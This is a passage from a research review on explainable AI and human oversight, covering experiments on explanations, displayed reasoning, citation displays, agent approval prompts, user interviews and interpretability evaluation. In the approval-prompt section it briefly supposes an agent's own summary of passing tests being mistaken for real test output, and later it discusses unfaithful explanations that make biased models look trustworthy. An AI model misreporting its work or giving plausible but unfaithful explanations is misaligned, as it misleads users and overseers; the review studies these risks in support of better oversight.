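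The result for logic questions favours explanations but needs similar caution. People who read the AI's written reasons were right 72.5% of the time, well above the AI's own 60%, and recovered from 48% of its errors. However, no group answered the questions without the AI, so the experiment can't show complementary performance. The revised version also still reports the same test statistic for error recovery and accuracy in this experiment. The much larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from explanations on questions from the same test.

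The researchers attribute the contrast between the two tasks to the form of the explanation. A reader has to translate sentences about shapes back into a picture, while a logical argument is already in words and can be checked step by step. This is plausible and fits Fok and Weld's emphasis on verification. The probabilities were also more informative in the puzzles, where they tracked how often the AI was right. In the logic questions, the language model often gave its answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong, so people learned little from seeing the number.

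The decision rule used the probabilities more directly, accepting the AI's answer when one option was clearly more probable than the others and otherwise using the person's answer. On the puzzles, this gave 69.5% accuracy, higher than any group of participants achieved. It is a promising way to divide the work, but people might answer differently if they knew they were getting only the hard cases.

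Explanations did not reliably improve decisions in other experiments either, but results differ on whether they made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations. iStart's press account *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real submissions to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions. When the model added a written explanation, evaluators followed its recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better.

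By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which explanations made no difference to people's confidence in their decisions. On a seven-point scale, they rated their confidence at 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict, 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty and 5.78 with neither. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they did respond to some of the information they saw.

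People's ratings of explanations are also a poor guide to what they learn. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learned about electrical circuits alone, with explanations from a language model, or with short explanations by experts, and then took tests in two related subjects. The model's explanations got higher quality ratings but gave no advantage over learning alone, while the experts' explanations improved people's initial performance. The researchers call these results exploratory.

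### Displayed reasoning

Many products now also display the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before or alongside its answer. This text can be many times longer than the answer. Designers often present it as a form of transparency, but it gives readers the new task of checking it for errors, and a single wrong step may be hidden in a page of sensible ones.

*Explaining Too Much?*, by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, tested how seeing a model's reasoning affects people's performance. In the study, 559 people solved ten logic problems in the style of the law school admission test. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw its full reasoning before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning next to the answer. The summary group performed about as well as the answer-only group.

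This experiment was much larger than the one by Cohen and colleagues and used a similar task, but its summaries of reasoning did not produce a gain as large as the 24 percentage points from the written explanations in the earlier experiment. A gain of that size therefore seems less likely to recur, although the two kinds of text differ. An explanation argues for an answer, while a summary of reasoning reports the steps that led to it and may include false starts.

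The full reasoning was long and came before the answer, while the summary was short and came with it, so any difference between those two groups could be due to length or timing. Reading the reasoning first might help people form their own view, or it might lead them to the model's conclusion before they have thought about the problem.

The stakes are highest when a reader has no other way to check an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models do not guarantee a correct solution, so users must decide whether to trust an answer, with the reasoning text as an aid. Maria might need the reasoning text if the assistant worked out how a change to a supplier's contract would affect next year's costs, but that is also where she would find it hardest to spot a wrong step.

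### Citations

A link to a source lets the reader check the model's text against something outside it, but it helps only if the source supports the sentence and the reader looks at it. In the medical experiment, each answer came with links. Participants reported basing their answers on their own reading of the linked sources in 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the group, but clicked on a link in only 31% to 35%. Some of the gap may come from people who read the list of links without opening any. One participant said that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

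Links also led some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment to reject an answer, either because it seemed to conflict with its own sources or because they couldn't find in those sources how the system had reached its conclusion. An inconsistency between an answer and its sources is a better reason for doubt than a randomly placed hedge, because it concerns that particular answer.

How a product displays its sources affects how people use them. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write a short argumentative essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care, with help from an AI that searched the web. Everyone had to exchange at least four messages with the AI and cite at least four sources. The AI gave the same kinds of source details to everyone, in one of four displays:

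| Display | How people saw the sources | Hovers over source cards | Sources opened to read | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible | In a list that people had to open | 5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover | On a card that appeared when people pointed at a citation | 6 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In a full list below each answer | 26 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | On cards beside the sentences that cited them | 33 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

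The figures are averages per person. Displays that kept sources visible led people to look over many more of them. People with the collapsible list, who saw the least at first, opened the most sources and spent the longest reading them. Those with hover cards could see a source's details without leaving the text, and often returned to writing right after adding a citation. The ranking of these displays therefore depends on whether designers measure clicks or hovers.

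None of the displays significantly changed how transparent people found the AI or how much they trusted it, so a questionnaire about transparency would not have revealed the differences in behaviour.

He and Liu also had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. On average, the sidebar was worse than the collapsible list when the AI gave few citations and better when it gave many. According to the published coefficients, the sidebar starts 0.36 points lower on the overall score and gains 0.02 points for each citation. The two displays would then be equal at

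0.36 / 0.02 = 18 citations

The coefficients are rounded, so the true figure could be from about 14 to 24. People saw an average of about 26 citations over the whole conversation. The researchers suggest that the sidebar worked as an external memory, which is more useful when there is more to keep track of.

Another possible explanation is that people who saw more citations asked more or better questions. The researchers assigned the displays at random, but the number of citations depended partly on the conversation. The study also had no group without sources, so it compares ways of showing sources but doesn't measure how much sources help. Participants had to cite four sources to finish, while someone asking a quick question at work might not open any. They also had to send four messages, and 61% ended the conversation as soon as they had done so.

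A link labelled "Source: email from Daniel" and a quotation of his sentence about Thursday would each satisfy the 2019 guideline on explanations equally well, but with only the link, Maria would have to check the email herself.

### Plans and approval prompts

Checking sources after an agent has acted may be too late. The 2026 principles for agents therefore recommend showing intentions as well as reasons, and many agents display a plan or ask for approval before they act.

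De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, argues that a text terminal, where users type commands and read the results line by line, is particularly good for this. He points out that several competing coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, centre on a stream of text. In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a login bug. The agent reports which file it has read and what is missing on line 42, shows the two lines it wants to add, and asks for a yes or no. After the user agrees, it saves the file and runs 14 tests.

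The same stream holds the request, the explanation, the approval and a record of what happened, and it lets the user change a plan in ordinary language. In another example, an agent proposes to check email formats and password strength on a form, and the user tells it to skip the passwords and check that usernames are unique. The agent revises the list and asks again, which is the kind of exchange Horvitz called for in his principles.

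De Masi argues that an agent that clicks through a graphical program is harder to supervise than one that works in a terminal, because a person can watch the clicks but can't easily inspect or repeat them. He still expects tasks such as visual design to need interfaces other than a terminal. He recommends that graphical agents log every action, show plans that users can edit, and let people who aren't experts in the program pause, redirect or undo the work.

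He argues from design theory and the success of existing tools, and offers no data from users. The popularity of terminal agents is weak evidence that people supervise them well. Developers may like these tools because they write good code, or because developers already worked in terminals. Some of the results he cites concern the agent rather than the person. For example, agents solved more programming problems with a text interface designed for them than with an ordinary command line. This supports giving agents text to work with, but it doesn't show that a person will notice when the text describes a mistake.

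People don't always check the text a system lets them inspect. In the medical experiment, they opened links in about a third of cases even though half of the answers were wrong, and an agent can produce far more text than a search engine does. In a terminal, a line reporting that 14 tests have passed might come from the testing program or from the language model's own summary, and only the testing program's output is independent evidence. Unless the interface marks the difference, a user could mistake the agent's summary for a record of what it did.

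De Masi also argues that ordinary language lowers the barrier to taking part. It does make it easier to tell an agent what to do, but judging the result still takes expertise. A person who can't read Python can approve a change to a program without being able to check it. De Masi cites a study in which experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI assistance but believed they were faster, so even experts can misjudge how well such a collaboration is going.

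Frequent approval prompts may also wear down the attention users need to check them. Suppose Maria's agent asks for approval 30 times while it arranges a client's visit, and one step in 20 is wrong. If she reads each prompt carefully, which takes five seconds, she catches 90% of the errors.

| Kind of step | Number of prompts | Time lost to an error | Average time saved by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
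| Looking something up | 25 | 10 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Booking or sending a message | 5 | 20 minutes | 54 seconds |

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, she should read the five important prompts and ignore the other 25. But if all 30 look alike, she can't tell which ones matter without reading them, and she may approve everything after a dozen harmless requests. An agent that asked only about bookings and messages would take less of her time and make each question more noticeable.

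Approving the whole plan at the start takes even less time, but it can't cover what the agent learns later. If the planned hotel is full and the agent picks another one an hour from the office, Maria hasn't approved that choice. The plan should require the agent to check with her again if the facts change.

De Masi suggests testing the terminal argument by having people oversee the same task through a clear text stream and through an opaque replay of a graphical interface, and measuring their trust, the accuracy of their interventions and the outcome. A graphical interface with an action log and an editable plan would be a fairer comparison, since he recommends those features. The experiment would also need some deliberately wrong steps, because a high approval rate could mean that the agent was reliable or that no one was reading, and researchers can distinguish the two only by seeing how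 people respond to a wrong step.

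## Interviews and field studies of users and practitioners

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which information people would see. Other researchers have asked users what they want to know about a system, or watched people use one in daily life. These studies are good at finding needs, obstacles and unplanned uses that no one had thought to test. Most don't measure whether people make better decisions once they get the information they asked for.

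### A bank of users' questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, listed questions that people might ask about an AI system. They worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer, borrowing types such as "why" and "why not" from research on context-aware computing, and arrived at nine categories. They then interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM, nearly all working on different products, about what their users wanted to know.

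The interviews produced 170 questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that made sense for only one product and used the rest to add a group called "Others". Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, count 43 questions in the resulting bank. Here are ten, some slightly shortened, with versions that Maria might ask:

| Category | Question in the bank | Maria's version |
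|---|---|---|
| Data | What kind of data does the system learn from? | Did it learn from emails like mine? |
| Output | How can I best utilize the output? | Should I check every proposal? |
| Performance | What kind of mistake is the system likely to make? | Does it mix up dates? |
| How | What is the system's overall logic? | What makes it propose a meeting? |
| Why | Why is this instance given this prediction? | Why did it propose Thursday? |
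| Why not | Why is the instance predicted P instead of Q? | Why this Thursday and not the next? |
| What if | What would the system predict if this instance changes? | What if Daniel had left out "lunch"? |
| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | What would Daniel have to write to get Friday? |
| How to still be this | What change is permitted to get the same prediction? | Could he leave out "noon" and still get Thursday? |
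| Others | How will the system change over time? | Will it learn from my corrections? |

The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions first. They said users asked these questions mainly after a surprising result, which agrees with Gregor and Benbasat's review of the expert-system studies. The answer could also determine what a user did next. For example, one designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. A user can do nothing about a delay caused by bad weather, but may be able to fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call.

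Explanation methods mostly address why a model made a prediction, not why it made that prediction instead of another. A designer who had tried LIME said it could show that a pair of jeans wouldn't sell because of its boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold. To check how common this gap was in language processing research, Shen and Huang sorted 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 by form of explanation and estimated from this which questions the papers addressed. About 75% addressed the first question, but under 1% addressed the second. The estimate is rough because one form of explanation can answer several questions. Shen and Huang also note that more work on the second question appeared soon afterwards.

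### Designers' doubts about accuracy figures

The designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance last, which surprised the researchers. Many hesitated to show accuracy figures because laypeople find them hard to interpret and because a system may do worse on a customer's data than it did in tests. Several also dismissed confidence scores. One said users couldn't tell from a score whether the system would do what they wanted.

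Performance information can still matter despite this ranking. In the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, a stated accuracy figure changed how often people followed the model, whether or not they would have asked for it. The designers also agreed that users need to know a system's limits, including the kinds of mistake it tends to make. Doctors who use a medical imaging product, for example, will put up with many false alarms because missing a tumour is much worse.

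The designers were also speaking for other people, and they all worked for one company, mostly on products for analysis and decision support. Their employer had its own interests. Product teams often wanted explanations so that more people would use a system, while some designers worried that an explanation would expose reasoning that users might find wrong or outdated.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a team building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, who asked between three and twelve questions each, 54 in total.

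One clinician, who had worked with AI before, asked about the main risk factors for a patient, and then what had helped other patients with the same risk profile. She also wanted to know the demographics of the people in the training data, so that if a prediction conflicted with her clinical experience, she could decide whether to rely on her own judgement. Feature attribution could answer only the first of these questions.

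### What bird-watchers wanted from an app

The designers in *Questioning the AI* were sceptical of confidence scores, but some users ask for them. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The participants ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who built it. Eight said they wanted the app to show its confidence, and one complained that they could not gauge how correct it was without a percentage.

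The interviews also show why a questionnaire can overstate how much users need explanations. In a survey based on the question bank, participants were curious about almost everything. When the researchers asked how much effort they would make to find out, many said they wouldn't make much. The exceptions had a background in AI or an unusually strong interest in birds. One participant preferred not to know how the AI worked, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

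But everyone wanted information that would help them use the app. When several birds were singing at once, they wanted to know which seconds of the recording had led to each name. Some asked what type of call the app had detected, since one species can make many sounds. Users can check these explanations by replaying those seconds and comparing them with a reference recording.

Participants had already found ways to learn the app's limits. Some had tried to fool it with bird impressions, and others had trimmed a recording or removed the location to see whether the answer changed. These tests answer "what if" questions, which the IBM designers rarely heard from their users. Perhaps people don't put such questions into words if they can try things out.

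The researchers then showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for one correct identification and two wrong ones:

- A heatmap of the parts of the photo that counted most.
- Similar photos from the training data.
- A list of features, such as a long beak, that counted for or against the answer.
- Parts of the photo matched with similar parts of training photos.

People preferred the last two, which resemble the way birders explain an identification to each other. Fourteen said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, twice as many as would use them to decide when to trust the app. Others wanted to learn how to take photos the app could identify more easily. One participant already chose side views and raised the contrast before uploading a picture. Another dismissed explanations that used heatmaps or similar photos because they wouldn't lead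 anyone to take a different photo.

These are only intentions. The mock-ups also didn't show how the app worked, because Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models. One participant said that a heatmap on "the right things" would increase their trust, but a sensible heatmap could accompany a wrong identification and mislead them. There is better evidence that explanations can meet the wish to learn. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations helped non-experts learn to tell birds apart, although people had to choose between only two species.

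### Guidance on acting

Clinicians also put practical use ahead of technical detail. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a system's output within their existing routines, while the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians also hoped a system would offer new insights that fitted the case in front of them, whereas the experts looked first at its measured performance.

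If only the experts wrote a system's instructions, they might describe its accuracy in detail but omit what a doctor should do when the system disagrees with a colleague. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for handling an uncertain or wrong output. They left much of the responsibility for trust and accountability to their institutions, so they might find it useful to be told whom to call.

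The reanalysis had eight people in each group, so it can show that such differences exist but not how common they are. The experts may still have been right, since a doctor who doesn't ask for the false-negative rate may need it to decide whether a negative result justifies sending a patient home. Translating the figure into advice, such as "repeat the test if symptoms persist", could satisfy both groups.

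People subject to a system's decisions have different concerns again. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 people with little technical knowledge from a job agency and from an apartment complex where mostly retirees live. Each person considered either an algorithm that predicts a jobseeker's chances of employment or a wristband that monitors older people's health, and had to decide whether an organisation should adopt it. They could ask a researcher anything for 15 minutes, then had another 15 minutes to ask questions with the help of the question bank.

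Participants who thought a system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Intentions fall under what Lee and See called purpose, and explanations of single predictions don't cover them. For example, a chart showing how much someone's age counted toward their score won't reassure them if they suspect that the employment office wants to cut support for people with low scores.

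The answers made participants more confident in their decisions but did not improve their understanding as much. Some had trouble finding the information they needed or judging how much they had understood, and some tried to rely on someone else to understand it for them. Participants had chosen their own questions and received personal answers, which is more than almost any product offers. Even with that much help, answering people's questions can leave them more confident than their understanding justifies.

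### Systems that people didn't know were there

Interviewers who ask users what questions they have about an AI system will miss people who don't know they are using one. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users and found that more than half didn't know an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts appeared in their news feed. Some had noticed a friend's posts were missing and concluded that the friend was hiding the posts or had lost interest in the friendship.

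The researchers built a tool that showed each person the filtered feed beside the full list of posts. Many were surprised and some were angry, especially when the missing posts came from close friends or family. By the end of the session, most had accepted the filtering. In a follow-up months later, they were about as satisfied with the feed as before, but they felt more in control and used the site more actively.

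The disclosure corrected a mistaken mental model that had affected how people saw their friends. Measuring only satisfaction would have missed this effect. The study also gives a reason to tell people about a system before they ask, which designers might overlook if they relied only on users' questions.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Information about a model is of little use if working conditions stop people from using the model properly. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses there photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes to check for damage that can lead to blindness. A specialist elsewhere might take weeks to read the photographs, while the AI system could give a result during the visit.

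The system had been very accurate in earlier tests, and its developers had designed it to reject photographs that weren't clear enough to assess. In the clinics it rejected about a fifth of all photographs. Nurses often worked in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and slow internet connections held up the queue while images uploaded. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease in the picture. For some this meant a long journey and time off work, so nurses discouraged some patients from taking part in the study.

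Rejecting an unclear image follows the advice of both Horvitz and the 2019 guidelines to do less when in doubt. In these clinics, however, rejections burdened patients, so in terms of Horvitz's theory, holding back had lower utility than the developers had assumed. Explaining the system's diagnoses wouldn't have solved this problem. Advice on why a photograph was rejected and how to take a better one, similar to what Merlin's users wanted, might have helped, but nurses would also have needed a dark room to follow it.

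Colleagues can also supply explanations an interface lacks. Kim and colleagues describe fieldwork by Elish and Watkins on Sepsis Watch, a deployed system that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses monitored the system, and physicians asked the nurses about it. A researcher who examined only the screen would have missed these conversations.

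### Experts who oversee an automatic grader

As AI systems take over whole tasks, more people will have the job of checking their output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had experts in psychology and computer science try this job in four workshops. A language model had graded students' answers to two exercises, with 41 answers to each, and the experts had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

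Many participants tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking for points it had awarded wrongly, or making sure borderline cases were graded fairly. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

Participants wanted insight into how the AI made its decisions, but they also wanted a clear account of their own responsibilities, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with the AI and with other people doing the same job. Research on explanations has mostly dealt with how the AI makes its decisions. The other needs matter because an overseer who is bored or unsure of the task may stop looking for errors, however good the explanations are. However, the workshops ended with paper mock-ups of interfaces, so they could not show whether a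 way of working that satisfied participants would also be effective. For example, an overseer who enjoys the easy tests could miss most of the errors if they occur in the difficult ones.

### What product teams use guidelines for

The needs of the people who build these systems also affect whether advice on transparency reaches a product. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 people, mostly designers and product managers, who had used Google's People + AI Guidebook. They came from 23 teams in 14 organisations, and 16 of the interviewees worked at Google.

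As the researchers expected, participants described how the guidebook had shaped products. They consulted the chapter on explainability and trust most. They consulted the chapter on collecting data least, often because they worked with models that someone else had already trained. Participants used "trust" for very different problems. In some products, users didn't understand what the system could do. In others, they understood but didn't believe it, or the system gave biased or wrong results. An explanation might help users understand what a system can do, but fixing biased or wrong results requires a better model.

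Participants also used the guidebook to teach. One gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and managers, and others turned its chapters into internal courses. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, usually because they wanted examples from their own field, and used the guidebook as a benchmark. One designer of medical imaging products wanted examples from medical imaging, not just from medicine. The guidebook also gave designers and engineers a shared vocabulary.

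Some practitioners used the guidebook to win arguments. A product manager said that a recommendation tied to a published principle was a stronger pitch than a personal preference. When data scientists asked one researcher whether the findings of an interview study would generalise, the researcher pointed to the guidebook for support. Citing the guidebook may help a team adopt a good idea, but it can also make a recommendation sound better tested than it is.

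Participants generally believed that the guidance had improved their products, but several found this hard to measure. They mentioned adoption, satisfaction, engagement and the share of tasks people completed. Maria's panel with reasons would probably have scored well on adoption, despite its extra errors.

The main complaint was that the guidebook helped teams improve a product they had already chosen but gave little help in deciding what to build. One data science team worked on predicting when a search had loaded all its results. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three, so explaining the prediction would not have made it useful. Asking users where they wanted AI didn't help teams decide what to build either, so one researcher proposed studying which parts of people's work were painful and then looking for where AI could help. A few teams had made their own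 lists of what AI can do, such as recommending or predicting, to guide their search for ideas.

All the participants had chosen to use the guidebook, so the interviews can't show how many teams ignore such advice or why. Two of the researchers had helped write industry guidelines, but they didn't conduct the interviews.

### Sharing details between designers and engineers

Designers may not be able to follow the guidelines alone. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, analysed 280 guidelines from industry sources and found that they covered the training data and the model as well as the interface and the user's mental model. In ordinary software development, designers specify what users will see and engineers decide how to build it, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. This division doesn't work if, for example, a designer has to explain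 a model's uncertainty, because the designer needs to know when the model is uncertain.

The researchers interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. They found that projects rarely began with users' needs, because designers had trouble specifying what an AI product should do before they knew what the model could do. More often, they designed around an existing capability. Successful teams delayed committing to a solution and shared what the researchers call leaky abstractions, which are improvised documents or displays that show people in other roles the low-level details that the usual division of work would hide.

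For Maria's assistant, this could be a spreadsheet of real emails, with the model's probability for each and a note of whether the sender wanted a meeting. A designer who had planned to write "very likely" beside every score of 0.80 might discover that only half of those proposals were right. An engineer reading the same rows with the designer might learn that users mind a missed request more than a false alarm, and adjust the model to match. The interviews don't prove that sharing like this makes teams succeed, since teams that already work well together may share more. But without it, a designer could follow the guideline on showing how well a system works and still give Maria the wrong figure.

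## Interpretability methods and the tests they have to pass

Engineers who want to know why a model gives half its 0.80 scores to the wrong emails can use methods such as LIME. These methods come from machine learning interpretability, a field that developed partly apart from the research on users. *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) mapped this separation by analyzing citations and topics, starting from 289 core papers on explanation and 12,412 papers that cited them. Some of the fields it covered, which included interpretable machine learning, context-aware computing, cognitive psychology and algorithmic accountability, were closely connected, while others were mostly isolated. Researchers in an isolated field may develop a way to answer "why not" questions without ever seeing the experiments on whether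 such answers help users.

### Several goals under one name

Lipton argues that "interpretability" covers several ideas, and that research on it differs in purpose as well as method. He says people ask for an interpretation when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. A scientist may want clues about causes, a doctor may want information to combine with her own judgement, and a court may want to know whether a prediction discriminates by race.

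One of his examples is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death, which was accurate because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of it and the prediction would stop being true. A test on past records could not reveal this problem, but someone who could see how the model used asthma might notice it.

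Serving one goal can work against another. Lipton notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple type of model partly because people can interpret it. But borrowers know some of the factors it uses, and they can improve their ratio of debt to available credit by asking for a higher limit, which doesn't make them better at repaying a loan.

### Three levels of evaluation

If interpretability has several goals, researchers need to say how they will know when a method has met one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that most evaluations relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation:

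| Level | Who takes part | A test of Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users, doing the real task | Maria and her colleagues handle their own email, and researchers count the wrong meetings |
| Human-grounded | Any people, doing a simplified task | Paid volunteers read the word scores and predict what the assistant will propose |
| Functionally grounded | No one | A program measures how closely LIME's simple formula matches the model |

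Tests with intended users take the most time and money but measure the benefit directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend including explanations written by people in these tests, as a standard for the automatic ones to meet.

Tests without people depend on earlier tests with people. If a researcher shows that a new method produces smaller decision trees, this is progress only if someone has already found that people understand smaller trees better. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want each level to inform the others. They imagine a grid with a row for every real task and a column for every method, where each cell shows how well people did. Statistical analysis could then identify what makes tasks alike, such as how long the user has to decide. But filling a single cell would take a whole experiment. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reports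 that researchers there rarely run tests on real tasks.

Some systems may need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite programs that sort letters by postal code and programs that choose advertisements. For these, either a mistake has no serious consequences or engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust an imperfect system.

### Contrastive explanation

Research on how people explain things to each other offers some guidance on what to test. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* brought this work to the attention of AI researchers. It draws on more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, according to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018).

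The best-known finding is that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else they had expected, which Miller calls the foil. Maria may ask why the assistant proposed Thursday when she really wants to know why it chose this Thursday and not the next one. Suppose the model adds up points for each date, with these invented values:

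| Evidence | Points for this Thursday | Points for next Thursday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message says "Thursday" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| The message says "lunch" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maria is free at noon | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Daniel wrote on Tuesday and didn't say "next" | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary feature attribution would rank "Thursday" highest, which doesn't answer her question. With the contrast, the explanation is only that Daniel wrote on Tuesday and didn't say "next". *Explainable AI* (2017) uses an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton to show why a contrastive explanation is often easier to give than a full one, since the explainer only has to know how the two cases differ and can ignore every cause they share.

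Researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe a small change to the input that would alter the result. For example, "If Daniel had written 'next Thursday', I would have proposed the 19th" is a counterfactual explanation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when a model has only two possible outputs. It also argues that the foil should reflect the user's own reasoning. If Maria had Friday in mind, a comparison with next Thursday won't help her, so the assistant has to find out or guess what she expected.

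Miller's review also found that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event, and that they choose what to mention based on what they think the listener believes. Statistics alone don't satisfy them. For example, if the system told Maria that "most messages like this one led to a meeting," she would still want to know why.

These findings describe the explanations people ask for and accept from one another. They don't show that contrastive explanations lead to better decisions. Selecting which reasons to give also carries a risk, because a system that gives one convincing reason out of ten may omit the one that would have alerted the user to an error.

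### Data scientists and their charts

Many interpretability tools are for data scientists, who may need less help than Maria. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* by watching 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a dataset, a trained model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools. One tool showed a readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each factor. The other used SHAP, which calculates Shapley scores for a model too complex to read.

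The researchers had hidden faults in the data. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age. This is a common way to fill in missing values, but here it taught the model that being 38 predicts a high income. The chart of age showed a sharp spike at 38.

Only four of the 11 participants found anything suspicious about it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three people noticed that two columns held the same information about education, three questioned some arbitrary groupings of working hours, and one noticed three different names for federal employees. Across these four faults, the participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections. They did better on two questions that pointed more directly at a problem, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding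 the charts at 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

The charts accurately showed that the model favoured people aged 38. The participants had the information they needed but used it to justify the model. Some said they trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important factors appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few in either group mentioned any suspicion, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it. People with the readable model answered more questions about the charts correctly than people with SHAP, and reported less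 mental effort.

### A simplified task that gave a different answer

Studies that involve people can still test the wrong thing. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a simplified task with a real one, using the same photographs of meals and the same two kinds of explanation in both. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, judged whether a meal contained more than a set share of fat. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

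In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision after seeing the true fat content and the explanation. In the real task, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation, and the rest saw only a recommendation or got no help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: predicted the AI's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
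| Simplified task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the real task, the photographs were clearly better than the ingredient lists at helping people catch the AI's errors, but the same people preferred the AI that gave ingredient lists. A researcher who ran only the simplified task would have concluded that people understood both explanations equally well, and one who relied on people's preferences would have chosen the less helpful explanation.

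Buçinca and colleagues think the simplified task gave misleading results because it forced people to study the explanations. In the real task, people could follow the AI without reading them, and probably did so more often when the explanation took more effort to read. A small follow-up supports this: when 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the simplified task. Having to talk about an explanation apparently made them think about it, so thinking aloud, a standard method for observing users, can change what they do.

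In the real task, explanations also improved overall accuracy, from 68% to 74%. That was a better result than most of the decision experiments found, but still below the 75% that the AI achieved alone.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In both studies, the information people saw could have been correct and still not have helped them. Explanations can also mislead people into trusting a model they shouldn't. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

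Suppose the model behind Maria's assistant has learned to rely on the signature "Sent from my phone", because people often arrange lunches from their phones. An explanation could report this or hide it:

| | Plausible to Maria | Implausible to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | None available for this model | "The phone signature counted most" |
| Unfaithful | "The words 'lunch' and 'Thursday' counted most" | "The word 'Maybe' counted most" |

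If Maria rated these explanations, she would probably give the highest mark to the one about lunch and Thursday. She would give a low mark to the one about the signature, although only that one would lead an engineer to the fault. A real example is Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which relied on the word "Posting".

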